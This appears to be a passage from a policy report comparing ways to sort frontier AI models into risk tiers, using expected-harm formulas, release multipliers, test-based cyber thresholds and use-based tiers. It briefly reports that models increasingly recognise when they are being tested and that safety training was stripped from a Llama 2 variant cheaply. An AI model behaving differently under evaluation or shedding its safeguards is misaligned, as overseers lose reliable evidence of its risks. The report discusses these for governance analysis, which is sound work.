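7. a classifier other than the developer
8. a rule for what happens when someone builds a car, a medical device or a hiring tool on the model

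The AI Act, SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks each lack several of these. The most developed attempt to supply them, by Anterola and colleagues, works best for cyberattacks.

### A common unit of harm

A company that sets one threshold for hacking and another for biological weapons may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore suggest measuring different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. Anterola and colleagues apply this idea to cyberattacks:

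Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They divide cybercrime into ten kinds, from phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. For ransomware against large companies, they assume that criminals without AI make 50,000 attempts a year, that half succeed, and that each success costs $4 million. That comes to $100 billion. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed:

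5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten kinds of crime, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues warn that the inputs are their own priors, chosen to illustrate the method. They adjusted the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, an external estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% is Mythos Preview's success rate on a simulated network, not against real companies. When they instead multiply estimates for each step of such an attack, they get 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They also leave out any benefit from the model helping defenders. If defenders used it to prevent three quarters of the extra low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

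Uncertainty this large is the main objection to using expected harm. Koessler and colleagues add that a company can exploit it by choosing low estimates, much as a company can choose a convenient event to count. One partial remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. Their broader answer is to limit the role of the estimates. Regulators or companies would use them to help set a capability threshold, and companies would then rely mainly on that threshold when deciding whether to release a model.

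Some harms may never fit the formula. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can usefully quantify damage to fundamental rights or to public information. They would use expected harm where the data allow it, written scenarios where they don't, and capabilities alone where even scenarios fail. This is sensible, but it means that expected harm can serve as the common unit for only some of the dangers.

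### Capability, release and use

Because wider access raises the danger without changing the model's abilities, Anterola and colleagues use a separate multiplier for each release condition, with public access through an interface set at 1:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Extra harm per year, central estimate | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
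| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers varies with the attacker. An identity check stops most petty criminals, but a foreign intelligence service can set up a company that looks legitimate.

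These multipliers are guesses too, and the result for vetted customers depends heavily on them. The table assumes that vetting leaves only 0.1% to 0.5% of the harm from the less skilled criminals. If it left 2%, the total would be about $1.2 billion instead of $0.32 billion. Better evidence would have to come from audits of how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get around the safeguards and how well the developer protects the model from theft.

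Rating release separately could also lead a developer to treat an unreleased model as safe, even though someone could steal it or employees could misuse it. A proposal from the Future of Life Institute addresses this by setting separate duties for training and deployment. A developer might need approval of its safety plan before training and, before deployment, a full argument that the system is safe.

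How a model is used needs its own rating because the multipliers don't measure it. Vetting customers keeps out criminals, but it doesn't stop an honest supermarket from using the model to rank job applicants badly.

### Multiply, or take the highest

Anterola and colleagues multiply capability by release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, instead rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record, and assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. The tier determines who may have access. Anyone could download a system in the lowest tier, which is for learning, while only vetted organisations could use one in the top tier.

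The highest-rating rule avoids a loophole in the AI Act, because a company can't lower a very capable model's tier by advertising it as a homework helper. The rule also needs no dollar figures. But it doesn't account for how risks accumulate. A system just below the top tier on all four ratings stays below it, although a capable, autonomous system in a sensitive field may be more dangerous than one that is extreme in a single respect.

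Multiplication does account for accumulation, but one optimistic input can outweigh all the others. If a developer claims that its vetting stops 99.9% of attackers, the formula divides the harm by a thousand, whatever the model can do. Multiplying makes sense once someone has measured the inputs. Until then, taking the highest rating is safer, because a doubtful claim about safeguards can't lower the tier.

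### How much risk is too much

A tier needs a limit, or the estimate has nothing to exceed. Anterola and colleagues borrow $1 billion from the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and run the formula backwards to find how much exposure that would allow:

Largest allowed multiplier = $1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015

To stay under $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. The figure ranges from about 7% under the lowest estimate for cybercrime as a whole to 0.7% under the highest. Anterola and colleagues treat it as a target for auditors and don't claim that any company's safeguards achieve it. They are more confident that an unrestricted public interface exceeds $1 billion, which holds across the whole range of estimates.

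The comparison with SB 53 is loose because SB 53 counts single incidents, while $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing. Most of these crimes are individually far too small to count as a catastrophe.

Other industries offer no obvious figure for acceptable risk that regulators of general-purpose models could copy. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Regulators of general-purpose models could therefore cite a precedent for almost any figure they chose.

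They would also have to decide what the limit covers. The US space industry used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch, each set at 30 in a million. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. Conversely, AI developers could divide a risk into many small categories and stay under the limit in each. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all the companies. If 12 companies each released one model that added $900 million of expected harm, every model would meet a $1 billion limit, but the total would be $10.8 billion.

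Some proposals don't set a number. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, tell developers to set a level of unacceptable risk and stop when they reach it, but don't say what the level should be. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also from Berkeley, recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. They set no red lines themselves, and rightly note that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A wide range is still informative if all of it is above the limit, as it is for public access to Mythos Preview. Writing down even a rough limit is also useful because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders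 can then see when a company weakens it.

### A test that outsiders can repeat

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold based on a test result rather than a dollar amount. A model reaches it by completing the 32-step attack on a simulated company network at least once, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The testers must fix the software and the number of attempts in advance. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six, so both would have reached the threshold when they came out in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards, while Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

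Setting the boundary at zero is practical because nobody has to defend 5% or 50% as the right success rate, and a first success marks a clear change from earlier models. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the statistical confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the matter. But with the method they specify, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still be enough.

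The opposite error, in which a capable model falls below the floor by chance, matters more for safety. A model that completes the attack once in 20 attempts on average has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing all ten runs and staying below the floor. With 60 runs, that chance drops to about 5%. A safety buffer, which Caputo and colleagues recommend for borderline cases, would also help. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed no runs but got through 16 of the 32 steps on average. A rule that required precautions at the halfway point would have applied to it, two months before the first model completed the attack.

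The floor and the dollar limit can give conflicting results. If a model failed every run and the estimates for other crimes stayed the same, the formula would still give $49.9 billion of extra harm from public access, about 50 times the limit. The model would be acceptable under the test but not under the formula. Anterola and colleagues say that the floor doesn't depend on the dollar calculation and would stand if those figures changed. That protects the floor from bad estimates, but a regulator would still need to know which result takes priority.

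Even a repeatable test can mislead if a model recognises it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anterola and colleagues rejected an older set of hacking challenges because leading models already solve about 93% of it. The test they chose instead is still hard enough, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it on several generations of models, but its results have not yet been independently replicated.

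### Why there is no floor for biological weapons

The same formula gives no usable threshold for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues can, at least in principle, check their assumptions about cybercrime against millions of attacks. But sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no meaningful rate of attempts or successes, so experts can only estimate how well a hypothetical group would do.

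They divide such an attack into stages and multiply the probabilities of completing each one. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of completing each of two difficult laboratory stages. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 20,000. A model that raised the chance of a workable plan to 100% would only double the overall chance, while one that raised both laboratory stages to 10% would multiply it by 100.

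Most of the available tests measure knowledge, which matters mainly in the early stages. On one test of practical virology, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. No existing test combines coverage of the whole process, enough difficulty for current models and independent validation, so Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future floor instead of setting one. A model might cross that floor if experts' estimates implied that the model at least doubled an attacker's chance of success, with the gains in the physical and laboratory stages. A cautious regulator might not want to wait for that evidence, because laboratory automation is already weakening some barriers that the calculation relies on.

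### Rate of progress for automated research

Automated AI research doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm. A company would cross their threshold if, for at least three months, its models improved at least five times faster than the earlier trend on an index that combines many benchmarks.

They chose these numbers to reconcile OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, and Anthropic's to double the earlier pace, measured over a year. The extra progress is the same if "several" means three:

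- At five times the pace, three months produce 15 months' worth of progress, a gain of 12 months.
- At double the pace, 12 months produce 24 months' worth, also a gain of 12 months.

Mythos Preview scored 16 points more on the index than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so it didn't cross the threshold.

The equivalence holds only for those exact durations. A company whose models improved at four times the old pace for a whole year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times as much, without ever crossing a threshold of five times the old pace. It would have met Anthropic's own threshold long before the year ended. A limit on the extra progress, such as 12 months gained within any one year, would cover both cases. But either rule would detect an acceleration late, because both rely on benchmarks.

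### When to classify a model again

A model's tier can become wrong without anyone changing the model. Someone may discover a new way around its safeguards, or write software that lets it work longer and use more tools. Caputo and colleagues propose classifying a model before training, using a forecast from its compute and data, then testing it during training, after training and before release. They also propose reassessing it after release if its abilities or the threats around it change significantly.

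Developers have too many models to retest every old one each time someone finds a new technique. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models of similar size and training, and testing one from each group. This would work only if similar models respond to new techniques in similar ways, which they say researchers still need to establish.

Models with open weights are harder to assign to a tier. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original are therefore weak evidence of how modified copies will behave, and the developer can't monitor or recall those copies. Reclassifying the original would change nothing for people who had already downloaded it. A developer of open weights would need to assess the model before release as if its safeguards were gone, and leave a margin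 for techniques that don't exist yet.

### Who decides the tier

Developers mostly classify their own models, using capability thresholds they wrote themselves. They have the best access and often the most expertise, but they also lose money if a model is placed in a higher tier. Internal checks are weak too. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies they reviewed scored zero on involving internal auditors.

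Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear, because the public would suffer most of the harm. Toh and Jain would have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, classify each model, and an international organisation publish the criteria.

An outside body that classifies models could be slow, lack technical staff, or become too close to the companies it examines. It would also need access to confidential material, as METR did when it assessed Anthropic's research. It might help to divide the work as medical device law does, where the maker classifies its own device and an outside body checks that classification for devices above the lowest class. For models, the outside body would also have to run some tests itself, because the budget and software a developer chooses for a test can decide whether a model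 passes.

### What a product inherits from its model

A rule for passing a model's tier on to the products that use it has to account for what the model can control in each product. Suppose a carmaker uses a model that has crossed the cyber floor to answer drivers' questions about the heating. The model's ability to attack computer networks is little reason to put the heating in a high tier, but its ability to find flaws in software matters a great deal if the same assistant can reach the car's controls.

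Under a useful principle from Barrett and colleagues, each duty should go to whoever has the information or ability to carry it out, or could most easily develop it. The model's developer can test for dangerous abilities and would pass on the results. The carmaker knows what the assistant is connected to, so it would assess whether the driver, a passenger or a hacker could use those abilities through the car.

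Some people object that a model developer, like an electricity supplier, can't be responsible for everything customers do with its product. Koessler and colleagues partly agree. They think risk limits for developers make most sense where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible. On that view, the developer should be responsible if a criminal uses the model directly to attack a hospital, but a carmaker that uses the model should be responsible for its car.

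That division doesn't account for failures shared across products. If 500 products use the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once. Each manufacturer sees only its own product and may reasonably give it a low tier. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to look for such correlated failures. Only the developer or a regulator is likely to know how many products share a model.

### The case against one scale

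A single scale makes value judgments look like arithmetic. Under the expected-harm formula, 100,000 phishing victims who lose $10,000 each count the same as one attack that causes $1 billion of damage. Some people would consider the attack much worse because it could close hospitals, while others would care more about the 100,000 victims, who may have lost their savings. Dutch nuclear regulators explicitly give extra weight to large accidents. For an accident that kills ten times as many people, they allow only a hundredth of the probability, whereas a limit on expected deaths would allow a tenth.

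A tiering also has to specify which harms it covers. Raman and colleagues criticise companies' frameworks for concentrating on catastrophic misuse and neglecting large-scale discrimination and damage to democratic norms. A scale in dollars or deaths would probably neglect these harms too, since they are the hardest to convert into either unit. Caputo and colleagues want regulators to consider benefits eventually, but think nobody can yet compare a model's contribution to curing cancer with the expected deaths from its misuse.

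A common scale could also fix early guesses in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is no stable scientific consensus on these risks and that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues write that governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold, unchanged since 2024, shows how an early number can persist. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on risk should go out of date more slowly than a list of required safeguards, because developers remain free to find better ways of meeting it. That is true of the limit, but the tests and multipliers behind it can still become outdated, so a common scale would need a deadline for regulators to review them.

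Sector rules also use information that a general scale would leave out. Risk ratings under ISO 26262 depend partly on whether a driver can brake in time, and those under medical device law depend partly on how urgently a patient needs treatment. Neither factor has an equivalent for a model that could be used in both cars and hospitals.

These objections are strong against a single scale for everything but weaker against a common scale for dangers that come from the model itself, such as its ability to attack networks, because no sector rule covers those dangers and the companies' own thresholds are hard to compare.

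### An illustration with two tiers

A scheme could keep both kinds of knowledge by giving every product two tiers, one for the model and one for the use. The example below is an illustration invented for this report. It covers only cyberattacks, and a real version would need a test for each danger.

The model tier depends on ability and release condition:

| Result on the simulated network attack | Internal use or vetted customers | Public interface or open weights |
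|---|---|---|
| Never completes it | 1 | 1 |
| Completes it at least once | 2 | 3 |

In tier 1, the developer publishes its test results and repeats the tests after major changes. In tier 2, the developer must also protect the model from theft, and an outside auditor measures how well it keeps attackers out. In tier 3, the developer may not release the model on those terms unless the auditor finds that the expected harm is below a public limit.

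The use tier depends on what could happen to the people affected. Tier A is for inconvenience, B for serious harm to the rights or livelihoods of a few people, and C for danger to life or serious harm to thousands. Where car or device law already grades a use more finely, that law's grade would replace the letter.

Suppose a developer offers a model to vetted businesses, and the model completes the simulated attack in two of ten runs. A software company uses the model to rank two million applicants for a supermarket chain. The product is 2C. The developer has to guard the model, check its customers and tell the software company about any weaknesses it has found, such as a tendency to underrate people with career gaps. The software company has to measure wrongful rejections for different groups and have an outside body check the results. The AI Act doesn't require this outside check for recruitment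 tools.

Several changes would alter one tier without affecting the other:

| Change | New result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software company switches to a model that never completes the attack | 1C | Applicants can still lose a job unfairly |
| A bakery uses the tool for 30 applicants | 2B | Far fewer people are at risk, but the model is the same |
| The software company adds a public chat window that passes any request to the model | 3C | Anyone can now try to use the model's hacking ability |
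| The developer publishes the weights | 3C | The developer can no longer control who has the model |

In the third case, the software company has changed the release condition, so it would need the auditor's approval or a filter that blocks everything except questions about jobs. Calling the window a "careers assistant" wouldn't help, because the tier depends on what the public can reach through it.

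The boundary between B and C is as arbitrary as any other, and a supplier might split two million applicants among many small contracts to stay in B. The scheme also can't show whether a 2C product is worse than a 3B one, so a regulator with staff for only one more inspection would still have to decide whether to use it on hacking or hiring.
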